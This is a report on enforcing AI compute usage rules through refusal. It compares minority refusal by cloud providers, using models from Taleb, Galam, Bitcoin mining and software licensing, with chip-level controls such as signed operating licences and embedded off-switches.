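# Enforcing usage rules for AI compute by refusal: minority providers and chip-level controls

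## What it means for a provider or a chip to refuse work

A fairly small number of firms produce, own and rent out the computing power, or compute, that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Whoever controls this compute can set usage rules, which are conditions on who may use it, for what, where, or at what scale. One way to enforce a usage rule is to refuse the work it forbids. In provider-level refusal, a compute provider (a company that rents out the computing power of AI chips it operates) declines or ends service. In chip-level refusal, the chip itself stops or limits work that doesn't meet set conditions.

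Suppose a company asks a cloud provider for 4,000 AI chips for three months to train a large language model, and a usage rule forbids the training run. AI chips are processors built for the large parallel calculations of AI, and most are graphics processing units (GPUs). Several parties could refuse the company, and some know much more about it than others.

### The request in technical terms

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than the other two technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms. People can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects that only a few companies make. Their computing power is easy to measure, and a large data centre full of them is hard to hide. An owner can also keep a user away from a chip. Refusal depends on this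 property, which the paper calls excludability.

Training is the stage at which a model learns from very large amounts of data, and it takes more compute than any other part of development. Inference is the use of the trained model, such as when a chatbot writes an answer. Data centres handle both, and large developers need a great deal of both. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and about half for inference (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

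The customer in the example wants a cluster, which is many chips working as a single system. High-speed links between the chips, called the interconnect, make this possible. Thousands of GPUs exchange data continuously while training a large model, as the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* explains, and operators usually keep a cluster in one place because distance makes the exchange less efficient. Four thousand chips scattered over forty sites would therefore be a much worse offer than the same chips in one hall. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, also sells networking equipment, which makes up about 15 to 20% of what it earns from data centres, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for counting chips.

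### Who could say no

The request goes to the cloud provider, but the chips have a history, and several companies had an earlier chance to refuse.

Nvidia designs chips, hires other firms to make them, and sells them. It could decline to supply a provider with a record of taking forbidden work, but it could not decline this particular job, because it sold the chips before the customer made the request, and after the sale the owner decides what they run. Google, by contrast, is designer, owner and provider. It designs its own AI chips, the tensor processing units (TPUs), while the chip company Broadcom handles their physical design and places the manufacturing orders. Google then uses the TPUs itself and rents some of them out.

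Further up the supply chain, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other companies design, using lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML to print the circuit patterns. Either company could refuse a business partner, but neither can see training runs, so a refusal would affect a whole product line or company rather than a particular piece of work.

The owner of the data centre supplies the building, electricity and cooling, and could evict a tenant. The owner is often, but not always, the cloud provider itself. Epoch AI cautions in *AI Chip Owners* that data-centre developers or outside investors co-own some of the compute it attributes to technology companies. A separate landlord may know its tenant well but nothing about the tenant's customers.

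The cloud provider is the only company that deals with the customer directly. It signs the contract, assigns the machines and sends the bill. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a paper on compute providers as intermediaries in AI regulation, gives providers four roles: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and acting against those who break rules. It argues that providers can use non-confidential information, most of which they already have, to work out a job's type (such as large-scale training or inference) and how much compute it has consumed. Compute consumption accumulates only while the job runs, so a provider that wants to refuse a customer beforehand has to rely on the size of the order and what the customer tells it.

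A job may also pass through two providers. Microsoft rents some compute from "neoclouds", newer firms that specialise in AI computing, and rents it on to its own customers. Either firm could refuse the 4,000-chip job, though the neocloud may never learn whose job it is. A developer that owns its chips needs no provider's consent, but before SpaceX acquired xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI was by Epoch AI's account the only major stand-alone AI developer that owned most of the compute it used.

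The chip itself could also refuse work. Sastry and colleagues discuss remote enforcement through hardware and physical limits on the links between chips, though they disagree among themselves about which such measures, if any, would be desirable. A mechanism on the chip would be present wherever the job ran, including in the data centre of an owner who doesn't rent from a cloud provider. But it would have little information beyond the chip's own measurements and any signed permission sent to it, whereas a cloud provider can also phone the customer.

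### What the rule tests

Anyone who has to refuse the run needs different information depending on why the rule forbids it, which has not mattered so far.

If a provider objects to the customer, it needs to know who the company is and probably who owns it, since a forbidden customer can order through a subsidiary. If it objects to the location, it needs to know where the chips are. The nationality of the chips' owner is a poor guide to their location, because the large American cloud companies often build data centres abroad.

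A rule on the amount of compute looks simpler, because the provider can count chips and hours. Sastry and colleagues list this ease of measurement among the main advantages of governing compute. But a customer can get around the limit by splitting a large order among several providers, each of which counts correctly and sees nothing wrong. A limit on amount also does nothing about small models with dangerous uses, such as specialised military systems, which Sastry and colleagues concede probably need some other form of control.

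The most demanding rules concern the content of the work. Distinguishing training from inference is already a coarse test of content. A rule against training a model on pathogen design, for example, would require the provider to know what the data are and what the model is for, and customers have good commercial reasons to keep that information private.

Actual rules mix these tests. The American export rule of November 2026 requires a licence when a data centre gives companies from China and certain other countries access to more than a set amount of compute, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate from the news site TechCrunch that this amount equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and reports that the rule exempts commercial recommender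 systems such as those of online shops. If the customer in the example had a Chinese parent company and wanted H100s, its order would be more than five times the limit.

### What counts as a minority

In this report, a "refusing minority" means those who enforce a usage rule while holding less than half of the relevant compute. Who qualifies depends largely on how "relevant" is defined. One can count firms, rentable compute, the installed base (all AI chips in service at a given time, old and new), or the supply of new chips, and the same company can seem negligible by one measure and dominant by another.

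Figures of uneven quality exist for each of these. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports rental market figures from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers the installed base, and a later Epoch AI chart shows the share that belongs to the "hyperscalers", here Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* ranks the suppliers of new chips. The counts of installed and new chips are in H100 equivalents, which convert every chip into a number of H100s according to its specified peak speed.

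| What one counts | Who holds how much | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud firms with about 1% of the world market or more | Amazon, Microsoft and Google are 3 of the 21 named | Third quarter of 2026 | Haranas |
| Cloud revenue | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, Oracle and Alibaba 4% each | Third quarter of 2026 | Haranas |
| Installed base | Five hyperscalers 71%, of which Google about 25 points; Chinese companies just over 5% | End of 2025 | Epoch AI, Epoch AI |
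| New chip supply | Nvidia 65.5%, Google 22%, AMD 5%, Amazon 5%, Huawei 3% | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Voronoi; shares other than Nvidia's worked out from its chip counts |

If Google alone refused the 4,000-chip job, the refusing minority would be one of 21 firms, with 16% of cloud revenue and a quarter of the installed base. If Amazon and Microsoft joined it, the three would still be only a seventh of the firms, but they would take 61% of the revenue, too much to count as a minority of the market. If any one of the three then dropped out, the other two would have less than half of the revenue.

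The revenue figures only roughly measure rentable AI compute. They cover all cloud services, and AI-specific services make up only about a third of the market, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). They also include firms like Anthropic, which owns very little of the hardware its models run on but has 2% of the market, mostly because it sells access to those models.

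The installed base, by contrast, can overstate a provider's share of the compute for rent, because much of the base is not for rent. Meta owns a great many AI chips and has no cloud division. Google's compute, equivalent to about 5 million H100s, is split among its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, its search and advertising products, and its cloud customers, but Google does not publish the proportions. Epoch AI's median estimate for DeepMind alone is about 1.6 million, with a range from 1 million to 2.5 million. A provider with a quarter of the world's AI compute may therefore account for a good deal less than a quarter of what the customer could rent. The estimates also leave out chips smuggled into China and do not subtract retired ones, although Epoch AI, in *AI Chip Sales*, expects retirements to make little difference.

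If Google's 5 million is a quarter of the total, the world had AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025. The job in the example would occupy one five-thousandth of them. The small Chinese share in the table is roughly a million H100 equivalents, enough for 250 jobs of that size, though all of that capacity might be in use or closed to this customer. A group described as "less than half" can therefore leave very little room for forbidden work or an enormous amount, depending on how big the work is.

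Nvidia does have a majority of the new supply. It would barely affect a count of refusing providers, because it is one firm and only a marginal provider of cloud computing, but its chips made up nearly two-thirds of new supply in late 2025, and Epoch AI puts them at over 60% of all AI compute. Its share is above 80% in the OECD's report, which counts only GPUs and so leaves out custom chips like Google's TPUs. Shares of new supply become shares of the installed base fairly quickly, because the world's total AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

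Concentration is more extreme further up the supply chain. TSMC's leadership said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI chips used its technology. No other firm has commercialised an alternative to ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography, which the latest generations of chips require. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML are a minority of the dozens of firms in the whole supply chain, but each could, in principle, stop most of the trade in its own layer. All three still depend on their customers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership records that Nvidia has repeatedly disclosed that its four or five largest buyers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. The largest buyers are the hyperscalers.

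### The question and the views on it

Can refusal enforce a usage rule on AI compute if only some providers refuse, or if the refusal is built into the chips?

One view is that a minority of providers can set the rule for everyone by refusing work, because the rest find it easier to go along than to keep a separate way of working. Nobody appears to have argued this in full for AI compute, so the case for it has to draw on work about minority rules, blockchains, licences and compute governance. A second view is that the chip itself should refuse, so that the rule applies wherever the hardware goes. Others think that refusal by companies or chips holds only if a government or a dominant supplier backs it. Some think nobody should build such controls, because they would enable surveillance and the concentration of power.

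## The view that a refusing minority can set the rule for everyone

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former options trader, calls the general idea the minority rule and devotes a chapter to it in *Skin in the Game* (2018). In his standard example, people who keep kosher eat only kosher food, while hardly anyone else minds whether food is kosher. *How small minorities can make much larger groups dance to their tune* (2016), a commentary on Taleb, explains that a supplier may therefore find it simpler to make everything kosher than to run two product lines. If it does, a small group of customers determines what everyone eats without persuading anyone.

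Supporters of provider-level refusal could hope that indifferent compute providers would fall in with the refusing ones in the same way.

### One insister in a group of four

Suppose 5% of a population insists on a rule and the other 95% don't care. People are placed at random in groups of four, such as households, and a group adopts the rule if at least one member insists on it. The chance that all four members are indifferent is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, so the other 18.5% of groups adopt the rule. If the households then meet in fours for dinner, and each gathering adopts the rule if at least one household follows it, the share under the rule rises to 1 − 0.815⁴, or 56%. A third round of grouping raises it to 96%.

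By the third round each gathering contains 64 people, and a random group of that size includes no insister just under 4% of the time. If only 1% of people insist, a fourth round brings 92% of the gatherings under the rule.

The result depends on two conditions that Taleb states. The rest must lose little by complying, since a household with even one member who hated kosher food would not easily agree to it. The insisters must also live among the rest. If they lived and dined only with each other, they would make up 5% of the gatherings in every round. *When the stubborn minority wins*, a blog post on Taleb's chapter, also argues that the insisters must be dispersed enough for the change to spread.

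In the market for compute, it is less clear who would do the insisting. In Taleb's example buyers insist and sellers adapt, but a cloud provider that refuses a job is a seller, and the customer may go to another provider. A provider is more like the kosher eater when it buys compute. If Microsoft rented only from neoclouds that refused forbidden training runs from all customers, each neocloud would have to choose between Microsoft's orders and the forbidden ones. Most would probably lose few orders by refusing forbidden runs, and one set of checks for all customers is cheaper than two.

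A job that needs several firms to agree, such as a landlord, a neocloud and the larger provider that rents from it, is like the group of four, because any one of the firms can stop the job on that route. Where the customer needs only one willing provider, the same calculation works against the refusers. If 5% of providers accept, a customer who asks sixteen at random has a 56% chance of finding at least one that will take the job.

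### Minorities that win by discussion

In Taleb's version, one person who insists on a rule binds three others to it. The physicist Serge Galam, in *Minority Opinion Spreading in Random Geometry* (2002), asked how a minority could win without that power. In his model, people discuss a proposed reform in small groups, and each group adopts the view of its majority. Then everyone moves to a new group at random and the discussion starts again. The only asymmetry is that a tied group turns against the reform, because Galam assumes that a group in doubt keeps what it knows.

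In groups of four, opponents of the reform therefore need two members to win, and its supporters need three. If the opponents' share is q, their share after one round is q⁴ + 4q³(1 − q) + 6q²(1 − q)². The three terms are the chances that a group contains four, three or two opponents. A share of about 23% stays the same from round to round. A minority above that level grows until it includes everyone, and a smaller one dies out. *Democratic Thwarting of Majority Rule in opinion dynamics* (2025) restates this threshold. Groups of three or five never tie, so the initial majority always wins with those group sizes.

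The table follows both rules in groups of four.

| Round | One insister is enough, starting at 5% | Two of four are enough, starting at 5% | Two of four are enough, starting at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5% | 1.4% | 35% |
| 2 | 56% | 0.1% | 43% |
| 3 | 96% | 0% | 58% |

The 5% minority that takes over in the first column has almost disappeared by the second round in the second column. The minority is equally large and equally well mixed in both columns, but in the second each member needs an ally.

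Galam also tried a mixture of group sizes from one to six. A reform that began with 70% support fell below half in six rounds and to nothing in eleven. He offers this as an explanation of why majorities for change so often disappear in public debate. But the winning minority in his model defends the status quo, which complicates applying the model to compute. Where providers already accept a kind of work, refusing it is the reform. Ties would therefore go to the providers that accept, and with groups of four, the refusers would have to start with more than 77% of providers. Ties could go to the refusers only where doubt already leads firms to say no, for instance because their lawyers can't tell whether a job is legal.

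*The role of inflexible minorities in the breaking of democratic opinion dynamics* (Galam and Jacobs, 2007) adds people who never change their minds to this model. With groups of three, a side is certain to win from any starting point if its inflexible supporters make up slightly more than 17% of the population. The process can be slow. A side that began with 20% inflexible supporters and no others needed fifteen rounds to win a majority.

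Equal numbers of inflexible people on both sides cancel this advantage, and the initial majority wins again. If more than 25% of people are inflexible on each side, opinion settles at an even split. But a modest lead in inflexible people is decisive, and a side with a little over 20.5% is sure to beat one with 15%. A provider that will take any paying job is as inflexible as one that always refuses, so counting the determined refusers is of little use without also counting the determined acceptors.

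*Neighborhood models of minority opinion spreading* notes that Galam's model redistributes people at random at every step, so nobody has lasting neighbours. But companies keep suppliers and customers for years, so a rule could take over one cluster of firms without ever reaching the next.

### Miners who refuse to build on a block

The people in Galam's model lose nothing by changing their minds, whereas firms have money at stake. Bitcoin is a case where we can calculate what a minority's refusal would cost the others.

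Bitcoin is a digital currency with a shared record of payments called the blockchain. Miners compete to add the next block of payments, and a miner's chance of winning equals its share of the network's computing power. The winner receives new coins plus the fees senders offered. Each block builds on an earlier one. When two miners build on the same block, the chain splits into branches, and miners normally continue on the longer branch. Miners earn nothing for blocks on the shorter branch.

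Miners who object to payments from a particular address could leave those payments out of their own blocks. *Operational Distributed Regulation for Bitcoin* (2014) explains that this alone fails because the fees give somebody a reason to include the payment, and one willing miner is enough to get it into the record. The objectors could also reject any block that contains such a payment, but a minority that does this ends up on the shorter branch and loses what it earned there. The same paper describes how a hostile sender could prevent the minority from doing any useful work by continually making forbidden payments. Permanently rejecting these blocks, known as punitive forking, requires more than half of the computing power, according to *A Survey on Security and Privacy Issues of Bitcoin* (2017).

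*Feather-fork*, a 2013 forum post that *Rational Censorship Attack* (2025) credits to A. Miller, proposed a scheme in which a miner refuses a payment for a short time and then gives up. According to Oettler's *Feather Forking*, the hope is that more than half of the network will come to refuse the payment too.

Miller's example is a miner with 20% of the computing power who announces that it will not build on the latest block if that block contains a payment from the blacklisted address. When another miner publishes such a block, the refusing miner starts a rival branch from the block before it. To overtake the offending block, the refusing miner must find the next two blocks in a row, which has a 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, chance of happening. If another miner finds a block first, the refusing miner gives up and rejoins the main chain.

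Any miner who includes the payment therefore faces a 4% risk of losing the reward for its block, and should ask for a fee of more than 4% of that reward. In August 2026 a block brought 3.125 new bitcoins at about $64,000 each, so 4% was roughly $8,000. A sender can pay that fee if the payment matters enough to them, so the threat makes the payment more expensive but doesn't ban it. The risk is the square of the refuser's share of mining power, so a miner with 10% of the power could impose a risk of only 1%, or about $2,000.

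In Miller's stronger version, the refuser won't build on the chain while the payment is in either of the two latest blocks. This puts the next miner at risk too, because if it builds on the offending block, the refuser may overtake both blocks. The next miner therefore has a reason not to build there, and the first miner can foresee this. If every miner thinks this way, Miller argues, none of them will include the payment at any fee. This is the closest the blockchain literature comes to the full minority claim, since in it one miner with a fifth of the mining power determines what all the others do.

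Bribes would make the threat even more effective. *Bribe & Fork* (2024) describes a refuser that promises to compensate other miners for any rewards they lose by joining its branch. Miller calculated that paying the miner of the next block could raise the risk from 4% to 20%, because the refuser would then need to find only one block itself. He doubted, however, that Bitcoin's rules at the time allowed such a payment directly.

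All of this depends on other miners believing the refuser's threat. If they do, the refuser may never have to carry it out, and the blacklist costs it almost nothing, as *A Survey on Security and Privacy Issues of Bitcoin* points out. Otherwise, it has to mine on a branch that loses 96% of the time.

The attack also requires the other miners to pay attention to the threat. Miller assumes that most of them try to maximise their income, and he concedes that the attack is impossible if more than half run the standard software, which builds on any valid block. *Analysing Attacks on Blockchain Systems in a Layer-based Approach* (2024) considers the attack unlikely for this reason. Indifference therefore helps Taleb's minority, which wins because the others don't care, but it hinders the Bitcoin attack, because miners who don't care keep using the standard software and never notice the threat.

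A more serious weakness in the comparison with compute is that a miner earns its reward only if other miners accept its block, whereas a cloud provider earns its money from the customer. A provider that takes the 4,000-chip job from the earlier example gets paid whatever Google or anyone else thinks of it. To deter that provider, refusing providers would have to be able to take something away from it, such as resale contracts, or perhaps access to other chips if chips could refuse to work with one another.

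### BIP-110 and the precedent of 2017

In August 2026 a group of Bitcoin users with very little mining power behind them tried to impose a rule. Bitcoin Improvement Proposal 110 (BIP-110) would have set a limit, lasting about a year, on how much arbitrary data, such as images, people could put into transactions. Its supporters saw such data as spam that burdened everyone running a node, a computer that checks blocks against the rules and passes them on.

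Miners could show support by setting a marker in their blocks. If 55% of the blocks in a 2,016-block period carried the marker, the rule would take effect early. Earlier changes of this type had usually required 95%. If miners did not reach 55%, nodes running the BIP-110 software would start rejecting every block without the marker once the chain reached a fixed point.

Jameson Lopp, one of the plan's harshest critics, collected the arguments for it in *BIP-110 Post Mortem* (2026). They are recognisably the minority rule, applied to miners' costs and income. A miner can set the marker for almost nothing, but loses the whole reward if its block is rejected, and that reward is much larger than the fees from embedded data. Supporters therefore expected miners to hold out until late, then switch in a rush once 30 to 40% of them had signalled.

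The expected rush did not happen. Only 51 of the 2,016 blocks (2.53%) in the last period before the deadline carried the marker, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *BIP-110 Fork Stalls at Two Blocks as Bitcoin Miners Refuse to Follow*. The Defiant's *BIP-110 Bitcoin Fork Stalls at Two Blocks as Its Only Miner Quits* reports that all 51 came from one mining pool, Ocean. Ocean's chief technology officer, Luke Dashjr, had written the original draft of the proposal.

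On 8 August the BIP-110 nodes rejected the first block without a marker and split off. A group of miners called Roughnecks made two blocks on the new branch and stopped about six hours after the second. According to Lopp, they later came back and made two more before giving up for good. The branch had inherited the main chain's mining difficulty, which Bitcoin adjusts only once every 2,016 blocks. At two blocks a day, the branch would have needed nearly three years to reach its first adjustment.

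The refusers were more numerous among the nodes. Two days after the split, 3,125 of the 27,046 nodes in one count (11.6%) were stuck at the end of the dead branch. Lopp warns that node counts are easy to inflate, but even if all these nodes were genuine, their operators had little that a miner needed. Eric Voskuil (2017), in *Moving towards user activated soft fork activation*, distinguishes Bitcoin's mining power from its economy, by which he means those who validate payments. A miner has to sell its coins, so a large exchange that rejects them can do it real harm, while a hobbyist's node at home can't. Peter Todd, a developer who opposed BIP-110, explained its failure similarly. He said that wide agreement among economic actors could have made it succeed, but its supporters were few and poor.

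Supporters often cited a 2017 Bitcoin precedent, BIP 148, a "user-activated" change in which node operators set the deadline and miners had to respond. Nodes running BIP 148 would have rejected blocks that didn't signal for SegWit, an upgrade that made room for more transactions in each block. Miners adopted another proposal, BIP 91, before the deadline, and the upgrade went ahead. At first glance, a minority of users seems to have forced the miners to act.

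Lopp objects that the nodes enforcing BIP 148 never had to carry out their threat, because BIP 91 made that unnecessary. The episode therefore can't show that the refusing nodes would have won a split. The threat may have worked, or the miners may have wanted a settlement for their own reasons.

Miners had more to gain from SegWit, which added capacity, than from BIP-110, which removed functions and would have cost them fees. Todd had also already shown that people could get around BIP-110 when he embedded its full text in a transaction that obeyed its rules. Miners in 2017 had a way to comply that most of them could adopt together. Miners in 2026 had no such option, and there was no sign that anyone important would punish them for ignoring the demand.

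Lopp writes that futures trading in 2017 also showed serious financial interest in a rival plan for larger blocks, which gave exchanges and miners a reason to prepare for a split. Nobody accepted his public offer of a similar contract on BIP-110. The only working prediction market on the proposal attracted bets worth 4.6 bitcoins in total, and its odds mostly implied a chance of success below 20%.

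Lopp also describes a "tolerant minority" that beat a refusing majority. In the summer of 2025, most Bitcoin nodes would not, by default, pass on transactions that paid less than a minimum fee. Users who wanted to pay less found nodes that would pass on their transactions. A transaction needs only one open route to a miner, so fewer than 10% of the nodes were enough to make the default ineffective. Lopp thinks a handful of well-connected nodes would be enough.

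### A licence that travels with the code

Software licences can spread a rule more gently. Under the GNU General Public License, or GPL, anyone may use, study, change and share a program, but whoever distributes software that contains any part of it must release that software under the GPL too. People call the licence viral because this condition still applies however many times the code is copied. Each new developer accepts the condition in return for the code, without having to be threatened or persuaded.

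In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Kozak propose doing the same for AI safety. AI researchers usually build on existing code and, increasingly, on models that others have trained, nearly all of it under permissive licences that impose few conditions. If most of this material instead carried a licence that required certain safety practices, the developers of the first artificial general intelligence (an AI system with broadly human-level abilities) would be more likely to follow them. The licence would combine broad principles with specific clauses that a court could enforce. It might also bind users to later versions, since researchers have yet to invent many of the safety measures it should require. However, Vendrov and Kozak expect that such an open-ended commitment would put people off.

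A committee of respected researchers could decide who had broken the licence, perhaps aided by an automated test. Owners could also sue, and Vendrov and Kozak find the GPL's record encouraging because courts in several countries have made large companies comply with it and pay damages. For a very serious breach, they suggest that everyone in the scheme stop publishing work that builds on the licensed code and models. They admit that lawsuits would not deter a state.

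A reader of the essay objected that the GPL's history suggests the opposite, because large companies carefully avoid GPL code and write their own versions. The reader thought no AI code was so hard to replace that Google would allow such a licence into its products. The reply was that the GPL is close to the worst case for a company because it rules out proprietary software, whereas most of the proposed safety clauses would add only a small overhead. Another commenter noted that firms could keep all their profits as long as they followed the safety rules. The objector conceded much of this. No one gave a similar answer to a separate worry that no lawyer could say whether a company was obeying a broad principle.

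The exchange depended on how burdensome it was to comply and how hard it was to do without the licensed material. Doing without would be harder with compute, because a rich company can rewrite a software library but can't quickly replace TSMC's factories or a hyperscaler's data centres. Enforcement would also be easier than with published code, whose copies can't be recalled, because a provider can switch off a customer's machines.

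But conditions on compute don't pass to later users the way a code license does, because the compute is used up once the customer has trained a model. The condition would last beyond training only if the rental contract attached it to the model and required the customer to impose it on whoever used the model next. The rule would then depend on the contract and the courts again, much like the GPL.

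### When refusal spreads

In all these cases, whether refusal by a minority spreads depends on the same conditions.

1. The refusers hold something that others need. Kosher customers have money to spend, and the author of GPL code has the code. Most BIP-110 nodes had nothing that miners wanted. A compute provider's share of the world's chips is a poor measure of this, because the chips may matter a great deal to its customers and not at all to a rival provider. What counts is how much other providers buy from it, sell to it or borrow from it.

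2. Complying is cheap. For a provider with thousands of ordinary customers, turning away one forbidden job may cost less than a separate set of procedures. For a small provider that depends on that one job, complying could mean closing down. The price that the forbidden customer offers matters as much as the cost of the paperwork, since in Miller's simplest version a large enough fee always gets the payment through.

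3. The threat is credible. Others have to notice it and believe that the refuser would carry it out at its own expense. A hyperscaler that was short of chips would find it painful to drop a neocloud for taking forbidden work, and the neocloud would know that.

4. The refusers deal with the rest. A boycott means little to someone who was never a customer. An American provider's refusal would put no pressure on a Chinese chip owner that neither bought from it nor sold to it.

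## The view that the chip itself should refuse

A Chinese company that no American provider deals with may still run American-designed chips. If those chips refused forbidden work, the usage rule could be enforced against the company without anyone having to trade with it or threaten it. This is the main attraction of chip-level refusal, which would keep working after the sale whether or not the data centre's operator enforced the rule.

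*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes this case for American export controls. Exporters check each buyer against an official list of banned organisations. A smuggler can set up a shell company within days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to uncover it and add it to the list. Once the chips have left, neither the exporter nor the Commerce Department can reliably tell who has them. The paper describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. The sellers could no longer refuse the sale by then, but chips that needed permission to run could still have stopped working.

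CNAS also expects such chips to allow lighter export rules. The United States restricts whole classes of chips partly because it can't control what happens to individual chips after they are sold. In October 2023 the Commerce Department asked for proposals for hardware that could limit the training of certain large models, and suggested that it could exempt such hardware from export controls. An exemption would give chip companies a commercial reason to build in the limits, because they could sell to customers they now have to turn away.

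Locked hardware is common in other products. Hardware in the iPhone keeps unauthorised applications off the device, and some video games rely on a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. But the owner of a data centre has physical access to its AI chips, and CNAS concedes that the designers of commercial mechanisms don't usually plan for a well-funded attacker with that access.

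### An operating licence, step by step

An operating licence is a signed digital permission that a chip needs to run. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) works out a simple version, which he calls offline licensing, for chips that already have some common security features.

Each chip has an identity number that its owner can read but can't easily change. The regulator holds a private key, a secret number that lets it sign messages. The chip's firmware, the low-level software that runs the device, contains the matching public key, which lets it check the regulator's signatures but not produce them. The manufacturer signs the firmware with its own key, and the chip starts only if that signature is valid. This stops an owner from installing firmware that lacks the licence check. A version counter that only goes up prevents the owner from returning to older firmware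 that the manufacturer signed before licences existed.

The licence then works as follows.

1. The owner sends the regulator the identity numbers of its chips, perhaps with details of who will use them, where and for what. An email would do, so the chips themselves don't need an internet connection.
2. If the regulator approves, it writes a small file for each chip. The file contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of work, and the regulator signs it.
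3. When the chip starts up, it looks for a licence in its memory. It accepts one only if the identity number is its own, the licence number is higher than any it has used before, the allowance makes sense, and the signature is the regulator's.
4. The chip records the licence number, so that nobody can use the same licence twice, and adds the allowance to a meter. It then runs normally while the meter counts down with every clock cycle, the basic tick of a processor.
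5. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no more computing until one arrives.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. An H100, which runs at roughly 1.7 billion cycles a second, would use that up in about a week. The 4,000-chip job from the earlier example would need more than 50,000 of these licences over three months, although software could handle nearly all of the requests. If the regulator discovered in the third week that the customer was breaking a rule, it could stop issuing licences, and the job would end once the chips used up the licences they already had.

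Petrie chose to measure clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to hours of use, which are easy to write into a regulation. But cycle counts don't show whether a chip is running a forbidden training run or a weather forecast, so the regulator has to judge the work before it signs. Petrie thinks his design is simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia put into some of its chips in 2021, because those limits had to recognise a type of work.

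In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) consider an expiring licence the only reliable form of remote off-switch. A chip's owner controls what reaches it and could block an order to stop. Blocking messages doesn't help the owner when a licence expires, because the chip needs a new licence to keep running.

A chip whose licence has expired could still work in a limited way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a version from the research organisation RAND in which the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance. Petrie and colleagues suggest fallback rules under which a chip without a licence could still work in a small cluster, or run a model that the authorities had approved as safe. These rules would protect owners from a regulator that made mistakes or abused its position. But the regulator couldn't reliably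 force owners to update them, so a loophole might stay open for as long as the chips lasted.

The simple version has several practical weaknesses. A chip without secure memory for storing its balance loses any unused allowance when it powers off. The tamper-resistant memory that records used licences may have room for only tens or hundreds of entries. In that case, the regulator would have to issue fewer, larger licences, and a refusal would take longer to have an effect. Owners could also save up licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. To prevent this, Petrie suggests that before issuing more, the regulator should require an attestation (a signed statement from the chip) that the chip has used its earlier licences.

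The scheme also depends on keeping the regulator's private key secret, since anyone who obtained it could license every chip. Petrie proposes requiring signatures from several regulators. He concedes that a firmware licence is vulnerable to physical attacks on the chip, but expects these to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

### Thousands of switches on one chip

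A firmware licence leaves the decision to one part of the chip, and an attacker who defeats that part can use the whole device. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, among the circuits that do the computing. Each block checks for permission independently and controls a small but essential operation nearby. One block might control part of an addition, and another might control a junction that sends data left or right.

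Every block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number, which the owner passes to whoever authorises use of the chip. The authoriser signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature before adding to its allowance. An old licence is useless because the block will practically never generate the same number again. When the allowance runs out, the block switches off the operation it controls.

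The arrangement resembles the group of four in Taleb's minority rule, where one insistent member was enough. A chip gives faulty results if it adds wrongly or misdirects data in even a few places, so an attacker who wanted to use it without permission would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie argues that this design puts the attacker in the harder position. In computer security the defender is normally in that position, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

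Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would use up to 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough once designers add protection against physical attacks. Such protection takes up space in bank cards and payment terminals. But even if the blocks were three times as large, they would use only 1.5% of the chip's transistors, so space is unlikely to be the deciding factor.

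The other drawbacks are harder to quantify. The blocks would complicate a chip's layout, and its designer would have to do much of the work. A fault in the blocks could stop a legitimate customer's job. If someone destroyed every copy of the authoriser's keys, all the chips that depended on them would stop working permanently, so Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places.

The chip would also have to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers when it requested licences. Operators who keep their data centres off the internet for security might object, because somebody could hide stolen data in those numbers. The 10-kilobyte figure fits a chip with fewer than 1,000 blocks, since each block needs its own 16-byte number. A chip with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes.

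Petrie would include several kinds of block, some using different cryptography and some using none, so that one mathematical breakthrough would not unlock the chip. But outsiders would still have to trust the design, the factory and the key installation, and Petrie expects this to require investigating all three in detail.

### A processor that checks claims

In their basic form, operating licences and embedded off-switches determine only whether a chip may run. Under the more ambitious proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), the hardware would also check what the chip is doing.

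Petrie and colleagues would add a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to an AI chip. The guarantee processor is a small, separate processor through which data and instructions would enter and leave the chip. The enclosure would surround both the chip and this processor. If somebody tried to open it, sensors would trigger a response that deletes the chip's secret keys and, in some versions, permanently disables the chip.

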